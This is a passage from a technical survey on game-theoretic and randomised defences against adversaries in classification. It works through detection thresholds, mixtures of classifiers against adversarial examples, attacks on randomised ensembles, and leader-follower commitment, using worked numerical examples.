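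With |V| possible inputs, the defender therefore needs at most |V| + 1 of the 2^|V| possible rules: a threshold at each reward, and a rule that flags nothing. For the five yes-or-no features, that means at most 33 rules out of more than four billion. The attacker also has fewer choices to consider, because inputs with the same reward have the same chance of detection. An intruder who makes ten moves, each against one of three servers or none, has more than a million possible sequences. If only the number of hits on each server affects the reward, these reduce to 286 cases.

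These thresholds apply to what an attacker would gain from an input, whereas an ordinary classifier scores how closely the input resembles past attacks. Logistic regression, for instance, always separates the two classes with a linear boundary. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that training cannot make such a classifier optimal unless the attacker's reward is also linear. However, the defender has to know that reward, which is harder to observe than past attacks.

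### The equilibrium formulas

List the distinct rewards in increasing order, r_1 to r_n. In equilibrium attackers use only the most rewarding inputs, from some r_k upwards, and the defender's thresholds cover the same range. In the interior of that range,

weight on the threshold at r_i = (r_i − r_{i−1}) / c_d

probability of an attack with reward r_i = ((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d) · P_N(r_i)

The threshold weights keep the attacker indifferent. Moving up from r_{i−1} to r_i earns the attacker r_i − r_{i−1} more, but exposes them to one more threshold, which lowers their expected payoff by c_d times that threshold's weight. The gain and loss cancel when the weight is (r_i − r_{i−1})/c_d.

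The attack probabilities keep the defender indifferent between flagging and not flagging. When it flags the inputs with reward r_i, the defender gains c_d for every attacker it catches and loses c_fa for every ordinary user it stops. If attackers used these inputs any more often, the defender would always flag them, and if any less often, it never would. Attackers therefore imitate ordinary users, but only on the rewarding inputs. If several inputs have the same reward, attackers choose among them in the same proportions as ordinary users do.

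In the app store, the second formula comes to 2 × P_N, which gives 0.2 for "many" and 0.6 for "some". It would give 1.2 for "few", but only 0.2 of the attackers' probability is left, so "few" gets 0.2. Under the first formula, the store sets its threshold at 2 with probability 1/4, sets it at 3 with probability 1/4, and flags nothing with the remaining probability of 1/2.

To confirm that this is an equilibrium, start with the attackers. The store flags "few" with probability 0, "some" with probability 1/4 and "many" with probability 1/2, so they earn

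- few: 1 − 4 × 0 = 1
- some: 2 − 4 × 1/4 = 1
- many: 3 − 4 × 1/2 = 1

The attackers' average reward before any bans is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2. Against them, the store gets

- flagging nothing: −2
- flagging "many": −2 + 4 × 0.2 − 8 × 0.1 = −2
- flagging "some" and "many": −2 + 4 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.4 = −2
- flagging everything: −2 + 4 × 1 − 8 × 1 = −6

The three rules in the store's mixture do equally well and flagging everything does worse, so neither side can gain by switching.

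Out of 1,000 apps, 200 are malicious, and they are distributed like this:

| Permissions | Ordinary apps | Malicious apps | Cost of flagging all | Gain from flagging all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few** | 480 | 40 | 960 | 160 |
| **Some** | 240 | 120 | 480 | 480 |
| **Many** | 80 | 40 | 160 | 160 |

A third of the apps that ask for "some" permissions are malicious, as are a third of those that ask for "many". The share is c_fa/(c_fa + c_d) for every reward in the interior of the range. A classifier trained on this data would rate "many" no more suspicious than "some", even though the store has to flag "many" twice as often, or all the attackers would switch to it.

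The store catches only a quarter of the malicious apps, 50 out of 200, and stops 100 ordinary ones. That looks poor, but a fixed rule does worse once attackers respond to it:

| Fixed rule | Attackers choose | They earn | False alarms cost | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag nothing** | Many | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Flag "many"** | Some | 2 | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| **Flag "some" and "many"** | Few | 1 | 3.2 | −4.2 |
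| **Flag everything** | Many | −1 | 8 | −7 |

The four rules that aren't thresholds give between −5.4 and −10.2. The best fixed rule therefore gives −2.8, while the mixture gives −2.

### What the mixture guarantees

Adding the defender's losses from false alarms to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing its equilibria. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also maximizes a player's worst-case payoff, so the defender in Dritsoula and colleagues' game gets at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does. In the app store example, every permission level gives attackers a payoff of exactly 1, and the store loses exactly 1 to false alarms. The store's payoff is therefore −2 even if the attackers choose their permissions at random.

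For this reason Dritsoula and colleagues recommend the mixture even to a defender who doubts that attackers are rational because many attacks come from automated scripts that nobody has tuned to the detector. But the mixture doesn't exploit a predictable script. If every malicious app asked for "many" permissions, a store that always flagged "many" would get 0.2 instead of −2. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest that a defender might first pick out attackers who follow a consistent pattern and use the mixture against the rest.

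The guarantee depends on the defender losing what the attacker gains. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that the defender's loss from an attack can differ from R(v) without changing anyone's equilibrium strategy, because in their model the loss occurs whether or not the detector flags the attack. But the guarantee can then fail. Suppose an app with "many" permissions still earns its developer 3 but does 10 in damage. The same strategies are still in equilibrium, and the store now gets −3.4. But attackers earn 1 from every permission level, so they could all ask for "many" without earning less, and the store would get −9.

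### When detection cancels the reward

Attackers in this model keep their reward even when caught. This fits malicious apps and fake news, which collects readers and advertising income before anyone labels it, but not filtered spam. Dritsoula and colleagues also take c_d to be the same for every attack and equal to what the defender gains from detection. This is reasonable if c_d stands for lost future income, such as advertising income that goes to a legitimate app once a malicious one is banned. The assumption doesn't fit tax audits, where the fine usually depends on the amount misreported.

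In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný studied a similar game in which a detected attack earns nothing and incurs a penalty. Their running example is an attacker who guesses passwords on a server. The defender decides how many login attempts per second should trigger an investigation, and the attacker decides how many to make. If the limit is fixed and known, the attacker stays just below it. Randomising the limit makes faster guessing riskier, so the attacker slows down or gives up.

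In one case that Lisý and colleagues study, the attacker gains 1 + t from an undetected attack of intensity t and loses 1 if the attack is detected. To make attacking unprofitable, the defender must detect intensity t with probability (1 + t)/(2 + t), which is 1/2 at t = 0 and 3/5 at t = 1/2. Since this probability rises continuously, no finite set of thresholds gives the exact optimum. They prove that a finite set can come as close as the defender likes, and estimate that at most 120 thresholds would keep the error below 5% in games like the ones they tested.

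Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, removed both restrictions. Let g(v) be what the attacker gains from v if the detector misses it, l(v) what the attacker loses if the detector flags it, and G the payoff to which the defender wants to hold the attacker. The smallest detection probability that does this is

π(v) = (g(v) − G) / (g(v) + l(v)), or 0 if that is negative.

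Setting g(v) = R(v) and l(v) = c_d − R(v) recovers the original model, with π(v) = (R(v) − G)/c_d. Setting G = 0, g = 1 + t and l = 1 gives π = (1 + t)/(2 + t) for the password guesser. The defender now chooses only G, weighing what attackers earn against the false alarms needed to keep their earnings at that level.

For filtered spam, l(v) is 0, so π(v) = 1 − G/g(v). This probability still rises with the reward, so the detector can still use thresholds on the reward, and only the weights change. If the app store could block malicious apps before they earned anything, and attackers lost nothing else when banned, its best G would be 2. It would flag "many" with probability 1/3 and never flag anything else, for a payoff of about −2.27. It would flag less than before because stopping an app would gain it at most 3 instead of 4.

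Thresholds on the reward can fail if the penalty for being detected varies. Suppose a tax cheat gains 2 from a small fraud and 3 from a large one, keeps the gain either way, and pays 4 if the small one is detected and 12 if the large one is. To hold the cheat to a payoff of 1, the tax office must detect the small fraud with probability 1/4 but the large one with probability only 1/6. No mixture of thresholds on the reward can do that, because each one flags the large fraud whenever it flags the small one. Roussillon and Loiseau instead put the threshold on π(v), the required probability of detection. The defender draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every input whose π(v) is at least that number.

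The same method works when the defender doesn't know which of several kinds of attacker they face but can assign a probability to each. The defender chooses one number G for each kind of attacker, however many inputs there are, and uses the highest π(v) that any of these numbers requires.

Roussillon and Loiseau used the amounts of 284,807 card payments that Europeans made in September 2013. Their simulated thief gains the amount of any payment that gets through and nothing from a blocked one, and blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fixed share of its value. When that share was 0.6%, the bank blocked €700 payments with a probability of about 0.9. At 7.4%, the probability was about 0.1. By the formula, the thief's expected gain is limited to about €70 per attempt in the first case and €630 in the second. The payments were real, but the thief behaved as the model assumes, so the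 results illustrate the shape of the solution and don't measure how well it would stop card fraud.

### Costs, penalties and a second sensor

Dritsoula and colleagues computed equilibria for a server that an attacker can access up to 100 times, earning 1 each time. Ordinary users access it about 20 times on average. With c_d = 120, c_fa = 140 and p = 0.2, attackers access the server at least 23 times. The defender uses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and flags nothing the remaining 36% of the time.

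Letting 100 accesses through 36% of the time is odd, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge, because an ordinary user has practically no chance of accessing the server that often. It can happen in equilibrium because a 64% chance of detection is enough to make 100 accesses no better for the attacker than 23. A real defender should still flag 100 accesses every time, since this would cause almost no false alarms and would catch any attacker who blunders.

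With a higher reward per access and the same c_d, attackers concentrated on the most rewarding attacks, and their payoff rose while the defender's fell. If the reward is high enough, attackers always attack at full strength even though the defender always catches them. This would happen in the app store if all rewards were five times as high, because moving from "some" to "many" would then add 5 to the attacker's payoff, while a ban would still subtract only 4.

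A higher penalty has the opposite effect. Doubling the penalty, c_d, halves the detection probability needed to hold attackers to a given payoff, and so halves the false alarms. But a harsher penalty may fall on innocent people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies classifiers combined with audits, finds that people who might cheat respond only to the product of the detection probability and the penalty. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations therefore prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection.

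Raising the cost of false alarms makes the defender flag less and lets attackers earn more. Dritsoula and colleagues found that the attacker's payoff rises in steps, and the app store shows why:

| Cost of a false alarm, c_fa | Store flags "some" | Store flags "many" | Attackers earn | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 2.5** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 − 0.5 c_fa |
| **2.5 to 10** | never | 1/4 | 2 | −2 − 0.1 c_fa |
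| **Above 10** | never | never | 3 | −3 |

Within each row the store's mixture stays the same, so the attackers' payoff does too. At exactly 2.5, the first two mixtures are both in equilibrium. The store gets −2.25 from either, as it must because the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, but attackers earn 1 in one and 2 in the other.

Dritsoula and colleagues infer from the steps that an attacker needs only a rough estimate of c_fa. But the attack probabilities are proportional to c_fa, so they change within a step. If c_fa fell from 2 to 1.5, the share of malicious apps asking for "some" permissions would fall from 0.6 to 0.45. An attacker who misjudges c_fa loses nothing as long as the defender keeps to the equilibrium mixture, but a defender who notices the error can exploit it.

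They also asked whether a defender should pay for a second sensor. In their example, an intruder accesses a valuable server up to twice, earning 1 each time, while scanning the rest of the network for other targets. Careless scanning earns 4.1 but produces many failed connections, while careful scanning earns 2 and produces few. Only 20% of ordinary users have many failed connections. Detection and false alarms each carry a penalty of 1.

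At first the defender sees only the number of accesses, so intruders always scan carelessly. The defender then secretly starts to monitor a second feature, failed connections, and its payoff rises. When intruders find out and respond, the payoff falls. In the new equilibrium, the defender is still better off than before, but has lost most of the initial gain. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that the most valuable feature is one the attacker doesn't know about, and that a feature attackers quickly discover may not be worth adding.

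The remaining gain in this example comes entirely from fewer false alarms. In both equilibria, the intruder can earn 5.1 by scanning carelessly and accessing the server once, which the defender doesn't flag. Without the sensor, the defender flags everyone who accesses the server twice, including 9% of ordinary users. With the sensor, the defender can flag only those who also have many failed connections. That includes 1.8% of ordinary users if the two features are independent.

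## Must a classifier randomise to resist adversarial examples?

The app store did better with a random mixture of thresholds than with any fixed rule. Machine-learning researchers have asked whether randomising would also protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel them. The attacker's distortion budget, ε, limits the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often set ε to 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

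Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, write the contest as a zero-sum game. The defender picks a classifier h, and the attacker picks a rule φ that moves each input by at most ε. R(h, φ) is the share of inputs that h then gets wrong. The defender tries to solve

inf_h sup_φ R(h, φ).

Inf and sup are the lowest and highest values a player can approach, even if no choice reaches them. Their order means the attacker picks φ knowing h. The highest error rate any attack can cause, sup_φ R(h, φ), is the classifier's adversarial risk. Unlike in the app store, every error benefits the attacker equally, and alterations within the budget carry no penalty.

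### Why fixed choices are unstable

Suppose each input is a single number and the two classes, + and −, are equally common. Both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but the + inputs have mean 1 and the − inputs have mean −1. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0 and gets 15.9% of inputs wrong. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 can raise the error rate to 30.9% by moving every + input left and every − input right by the full amount.

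These two choices form a pure equilibrium. No attack does more damage to a boundary at 0, and because the shifted distributions have means of 0.5 and −0.5, no other classifier does better against this attack. Pinot and colleagues call an equilibrium of this kind trivial, because the attacker needlessly moves many inputs that are either too far from 0 to cross it or already on the wrong side.

Now suppose the attacker loses λ, between 0 and 1, for each input it moves and still gains 1 for each error. The attacker will move only the inputs on the correct side of 0 and within 0.5 of it. All the + inputs between 0 and 0.5 leave that strip, so only − inputs remain there. All the − inputs between −0.5 and 0 leave too, so that strip contains only + inputs. The defender's best response is to swap the labels of the two strips, which cuts the error rate against this attack to 6.7%. But the swapped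 classifier has new boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, so the attacker will change the attack.

Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists once the attacker is penalised for needless moves, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that grows with distance. The best attack on a classifier always clears one class out of the strip beside the boundary, which gives the defender a reason to relabel that strip. In the game without a penalty, needless moves refilled the strips and hid this problem. They conclude that adversarial training, in which the defender trains a classifier on adversarial examples, can never give a perfect defence, because a different attack will work on the retrained classifier.

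They also prove that, when attacks have a cost, a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the defender uses the original classifier 90% of the time and the swapped one 10% of the time. Against the original classifier alone, moving a + input from just right of 0 to just left of it gave the attacker a payoff of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Against the mixture, the move works only 90% of the time, so the payoff is 0.7. The swapped classifier makes + inputs between 0.5 and 1 vulnerable, but the attacker doesn't move them because each move would cost 0.2 for a 10% chance of an error. Over all inputs, the attacker's average payoff (the error rate minus the cost of the moves) falls from 0.279 to 0.254.

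The proof requires the defender to use the second classifier with a probability below λ, so the smaller the penalty for attacking, the less the defender can randomise. When there is no penalty, no mixture beats the boundary at 0 in this example. The attacker can always shift both distributions, and then every classifier, random or not, gets at least 30.9% of inputs wrong.

### An even mixture of two classifiers

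In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both sides randomise and again put no penalty on attacks. In their example, half of all inputs belong to class − and are at 0. The other half belong to class +, with equal numbers at −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers: f₁ labels an input + if it is below −1/2, and f₂ labels it + if it is above 1/2.

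With no attack, each classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong, because each misses one of the two groups of + inputs. Under attack, each gets everything wrong. The attacker moves all the + inputs to 0, where both classifiers answer −. To fool f₁ the attacker also moves the − inputs to −1, and to fool f₂ moves them to +1. These are the error rates, with the + inputs always at 0:

| | − inputs moved to −1 | − inputs moved to +1 |
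|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **f₂** | 1/2 | 1 |

If the defender chooses between f₁ and f₂ by coin toss for each input, the attacker can fool only one of them with any given − input. The + inputs then contribute 1/2 to the error rate and the − inputs contribute 1/4, for a total of 3/4.

The attacker does equally well against this mixture by always moving the − inputs to +1. But a defender who noticed this could switch to f₁ and cut the error rate to 1/2. The pair of strategies is stable only if the attacker sends half the − inputs each way. Both classifiers then have an error rate of 3/4, and neither side can gain by changing.

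The example depends on the defender having only these two classifiers. A rule that labels everything + misclassifies only the − inputs, whatever the attacker does, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move every input to 0 and make the two classes identical.

### When the two orders of play give the same value

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games, but the defender may have infinitely many classifiers to choose from and the attacker infinitely many ways to alter an image. Meunier and colleagues prove that

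inf_μ max_Q E[loss] = max_Q inf_μ E[loss].

Here μ is the defender's mixture of classifiers, and Q is any altered version of the data in which no input has moved by more than ε. An attacker who randomises can split the inputs at one point among several destinations, as in the example. The left side is the lowest risk the defender can achieve if the attacker sees the mixture but not which classifier is drawn from it. On the right side, the attacker commits first. By the theorem, the difference between the two sides, called the duality gap, is zero.

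The loss must be bounded, non-negative and upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that the loss can't suddenly drop when an input reaches the point it has been approaching. A loss that counts errors meets this condition if the classifier's score is continuous and a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. The attacker always has a best response against such a classifier because the boundary counts in its favour, whereas the attacker had none against the detector that flagged alterations of t or more. The theorem also requires the set of points within a given distance of an input to be compact, as it is for images.

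The attacker therefore always reaches the maximum, but the defender may not reach the infimum. If a neural network's weights can grow without limit, for example, the mixtures may keep improving without any being the best. So the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria. For any δ > 0, some mixture comes within δ of the value.

An exact equilibrium exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers, or if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in their parameters. However, lower semicontinuity usually fails when boundary cases count as errors.

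The theorem guarantees that mixtures of classifiers can get as close to the game's value as the defender likes. A single classifier might do so too, so the theorem doesn't show that randomising is necessary.

Meunier and colleagues also proposed algorithms for finding mixtures and tested one on CIFAR-10. Mixtures of neural networks beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point. However, training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long. They cautioned that the experiments required so much computation that it was hard to draw precise conclusions.

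### Randomising to hide the rule

Earlier work had used random classifiers to make a detector harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, consider an attacker who watches how a detector labels inputs and trains a copy on those labels. They prove that if the defender could learn its rule efficiently from data, the attacker can also learn it efficiently, to any desired accuracy.

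Randomising between two classifiers limits the copy. If they disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender uses the less accurate one with probability p, the best copy has an error rate of

Δ · min(p, 1 − p).

If a defender chooses at random between two classifiers that disagree on 10% of inputs, using each equally often, an attacker will mispredict the output on 5% of inputs on average. Accurate classifiers can't disagree very often, so a defender who wants to make the output harder to predict has to accept more classification errors.

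Vorobeychik and Li give the attacker's copying error a weight β and the defender's own error a weight 1 − β. As p rises from 0 to 1/2, both errors grow at constant rates. Beyond 1/2, the copying error falls again. The best p is therefore either 0 or 1/2, unless the two tie. Suppose β = 0.2, Δ = 10%, and the better classifier has an error rate of 5%. The defender should use both classifiers equally often if the worse one has an error rate of 7%, but only the better one if that rate is 8%. In the two-tunings game, by contrast, the best probabilities shifted gradually with the payoffs.

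When Vorobeychik and Li added explicit models of the attack, the defender still tended to choose one of two extremes: an even mix of the classifiers, which was best against targeted attacks, or the better classifier alone, which was typically best against indiscriminate ones.

They also tested the copying attack on spam filters trained on emails from the energy company Enron. For each random filter, they split the words into two sets and trained one classifier on each set. Randomising between the two made copying harder, but this advantage shrank as the defender used more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

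Rota Bulò and colleagues (2017) studied randomized prediction games, in which both the classifier and the attacker draw their strategies from probability distributions. These games extend the static prediction games of Brückner and colleagues, in which players make deterministic choices. Pinot and colleagues point out that such work dealt with restricted games to which the classical existence theorems apply.

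### A gain that disappeared under a better attack

Pinot and colleagues turned their proof into a training method, boosted adversarial training. The defender first produces a classifier by adversarial training, then trains a second one on adversarial examples made to fool the first. In their main test, the defender used the second classifier 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. The mixture was less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, at 0.80 compared with 0.83.

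They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and keeps the total change within the budget. To attack a mixture, they increased the average loss of the two classifiers. Researchers had recommended this averaging for testing randomised defences, but Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that it can miss easy attacks.

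Suppose an input sits at the origin of a plane and the attacker can move it by up to 1. One classifier misclassifies it if its first coordinate exceeds 0.9, and the other does if its second coordinate exceeds 0.9. The average loss rises equally along both axes, so an attack that follows it moves the input diagonally, to about (0.71, 0.71), and fools neither classifier, although moving straight along either axis would fool one of them.

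Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that avoids this problem. It goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most, and looks for a change to the current alteration that would fool that classifier as well. It keeps the change if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for linear classifiers with two labels, the attack finds an alteration within the budget that fools at least one classifier, provided that such an alteration exists and every classifier is correct on the original input.

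They then trained mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of two small networks had an accuracy of 61.1% under the averaging attack but only 40.7% under the new one. The adversarially trained network alone had 45.7%. The mixture also did worse than its adversarially trained member in the other 15 comparisons, which covered several network designs, four datasets and two ways of measuring the distortion. When they varied the probabilities, the best policy was always to use only the adversarially trained network.

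Simple arithmetic could have shown that an attack leaving the mixture's accuracy at 61.1% was not the best available. In these mixtures, the defender used the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time. An attacker who targeted only that network would hold the mixture's accuracy to at most 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 51%.

These results don't contradict the theorem that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if attacks carry a penalty and the defender uses the second classifier with a probability below that penalty. The attacks in the experiments carried no penalty within the budget, so the theorem didn't apply to them.

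*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) proves that a random mixture of classifiers never has a higher adversarial risk than its worst member. The paper also constructs a case in which a deterministic classifier that averages its members' scores has a higher adversarial risk than every member.

### When one fixed rule does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They start with a formula for what mixing gains. For each input, take the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool with some alteration, and subtract the highest probability of an error that any single alteration can cause. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two coins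 match and the other wins if they don't. Then

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average gap.

In Meunier and colleagues' example, the attacker can move a − input to fool either classifier, but no single move fools both, so the gap for − inputs is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The gap for + inputs is zero, because moving them to 0 fools both classifiers. The average gap is 1/4, and the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

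A mixture may beat its members and still be no better than some other deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes, such a classifier always exists. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier labels x as +. Suppose an attacker can raise h to at most 0.3 on a certain − input, so the random classifier gets that input wrong 30% of the time under attack. A deterministic classifier can instead label an input + whenever h(x) is above a threshold α. The attacker can fool it only if α is below 0.3, which would also happen 30% of the time if α were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

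The same reasoning applies to + inputs. The random classifier's risk is therefore at least the average risk of the threshold classifiers, and equals it if h is continuous or takes finitely many values. At least one threshold classifier has a risk no higher than this average. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier with risk 1, and thresholds of 1/2 or more give one that always answers −, which has risk 1/2. The average is 3/4, which equals the mixture's risk, so the classifier that always answers − has a lower risk than the mixture.

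This result applies to detection because a detector has two labels, and the argument still holds if the attacker can alter only the malicious inputs. Yet in the app store, a random mixture of thresholds beat every fixed rule. Malicious developers there had to give up some of their reward to make detection less likely, and a random threshold led them to give up more than any fixed threshold with the same level of false alarms. An attacker who can alter inputs freely within a budget gives up no reward, so a defender that can use any classifier gains nothing by randomising.

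A single classifier often can't match a random mixture of classifiers of the same type. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/3 and an even mixture of two has a risk of 1/4. A threshold classifier matches the mixture, but it isn't linear. For a mixture of M classifiers with equal weights, it labels an input + if more than a certain number of them do, so there are only M such rules to compare. But the defender has to run all M classifiers on every input, while a random mixture runs only one.

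*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes another way to remove the randomness. The defender makes several random draws in advance, keeps them, and labels every input by majority vote among the resulting classifiers. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options the attacker has. Voting helps when the random classifier is right more than half the time on the altered input. If it is right only 40% of the time and there are two labels, a large vote will almost always be wrong.

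These comparisons concern finished classifiers. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a defender who learns from a sequence of T inputs, each of which its sender can exchange for a neighbouring one. If some rule available to the defender would make no mistakes, a learner that randomises can keep its expected number of mistakes to the order of

min{√(T d log Δ), d Δ log Δ},

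where Δ is now the largest number of neighbours an input has and d measures how hard the set of rules is to learn. With 10,000 inputs, d = 4 and Δ = 1,000, the two terms are about 200 and 4,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. So when senders have many options, the square-root term gives a much lower limit. In the worst case no randomised learner can do much better, because the paper proves a lower bound that differs only by logarithmic factors.

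### More than two classes

The threshold argument relies on having only two labels. With more labels, randomising can help even a defender who can use any classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, give an example with five equally common inputs, each from a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours, but no other pair, to a common point.

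A deterministic classifier gives only one label at each common point, so it can't protect both neighbours that share the point. Any three of the five inputs in a ring include a pair of neighbours, so the classifier can protect at most two inputs and its adversarial risk is at least 3/5. A random classifier can choose either neighbour's label with equal probability at each common point. Each input is then classified correctly half the time wherever the attacker moves it, so the risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the probabilities of labelling two neighbours correctly at their common point can't add up to more than 1.

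The gap can be much larger. Suppose there are K inputs from K different classes, and the attacker can make any two of them identical but never three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, while a random one can protect each input half the time. With ten classes, the risk is 0.9 for the deterministic classifier and 0.5 for the random one. As the number of classes grows, the difference approaches 1/2.

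Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that randomising can help only if the overlaps between inputs form certain patterns. One is a ring with an odd number of inputs, at least five, in which only neighbours overlap. Another is a group in which every two inputs share a common point but the whole group does not. The second pattern can't occur if the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value, as it does in many CIFAR-10 tests. Neither pattern can occur with two classes, which agrees with the threshold argument. Checking whether a dataset contains any of the necessary patterns is fairly quick, but deciding whether the gain from randomising exceeds a given amount is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their examples are constructed to produce a large gain, so they don't show how much real image classifiers could gain.

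### Attackers who can try again

Adversarial risk measures the average over single attempts. If the defender makes a fresh random draw each time, an attacker can resubmit the same input and may get a different answer. If each independent try has a 0.55 chance of detection, an attacker who tries three times evades detection at least once with probability 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%.

An attacker can resubmit the same input to a random classifier until it makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it is right on all N independent tries with probability p^N. If the defender instead makes one random draw and keeps it, the classifier gives the same answer every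 time, so the probability that it is right on all N tries is still p. For p = 0.9 and ten tries, the probabilities are 0.35 with fresh draws and 0.9 with a fixed one.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on their labels. They compared it with a deterministic version that used the same noise every time. As the attacker made more attempts, the random version became less accurate than the deterministic one. This happened even with 100 noisy copies per vote, although voting makes the answers much less variable.

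They also asked whether fixing the noise makes a defence easier to break when the attacker knows the model and can optimise the alteration. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions had the same accuracy under attack once the vote included about five copies. A second defence, which adds noise and then cleans up the image with a trained model, also had nearly the same accuracy in both versions.

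DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, was a partial exception. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the protection comes from cleaning the image. The 21-point gap between random and fixed noise could be a real benefit of randomness, or the attack could work poorly against changing noise and so overstate the random version's accuracy, as the averaging attack did for mixtures.

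The importance of the Nag Factor depends on how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails. If the attacker gains G from a success and loses c each time the detector catches them, one try at a detection rate of 0.55 is worthwhile when 0.45G exceeds 0.55c, or when G is more than about 1.22c. An attacker who keeps trying until something gets through expects to be caught 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times first, so the condition is the same. Retrying therefore doesn't make an unprofitable attack profitable, but it makes a profitable one nearly certain to succeed. If the defender bans the sender after one detection and new accounts are expensive, the average over single attempts is the right measure. For a malware author who can scan the same file again without penalty, p^N is a better measure.

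If the detector picks a rule at random once and then keeps it, an attacker who can query the detector may learn which rule is in use, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did with spam filters.

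## Does it matter who moves first and who knows what?

An attacker who has worked out which rule a randomised detector drew is better placed than one who knows only the odds of each rule. In the two-tunings game, tuning 1 catches 0.9 of attacks by method 1 and 0.3 by method 2, while tuning 2 catches 0.2 and 0.8. The detection rate that the defender can guarantee depends on what the attacker sees before choosing:

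| What the attacker sees | Defender's best strategy | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Even mix | 0.55 |
| **The probabilities, but not the draw** | Even mix | 0.55 |
| **The tuning in use** | Always tuning 1 | 0.30 |

If the attacker sees nothing, the two sides in effect move at the same time, even if one acts earlier. If the attacker sees the probabilities or the tuning, the two sides play a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds.

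The even mix is still safe if the attacker knows its probabilities, but the draw has to stay secret. If the defender tosses a coin and the attacker sees how it lands, the attacker always picks the method that the current tuning misses, and detection averages 0.25, which is worse than always using tuning 1. A leader gains nothing by randomizing if the follower can see the draw. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from drawing a pure strategy and committing to that.

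A defender who can hide the draw should never use the compromise tuning, which catches either method half the time, but it is the best choice against an attacker who sees the tuning, because it guarantees 0.50. A virus scanner that runs on the attacker's own computer faces roughly this kind of attacker. A mail provider that draws a new rule for each message on its own servers is closer to the case where the attacker learns only the probabilities.

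### When it pays to commit

In a finite zero-sum game, the leader neither gains nor loses by committing to the right mixed strategy, because the minimax theorem implies that announcing a mixture can secure the value of the game but no more. In Conitzer's example, announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors lets the opponent win with paper, but announcing that you will play each option with probability one third does no harm.

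In a nonzero-sum game, commitment can also change what the attacker wants to do. Suppose an online marketplace can't stop a fraudulent sale but can audit it afterwards. A fraud costs the marketplace 2 whether or not it audits, and an audit costs it 1. The fraudster gains 1 from an unaudited fraud and loses 1 from an audited one. The marketplace's payoff is listed first.

| | Attack | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
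| **No audit** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Audit** | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

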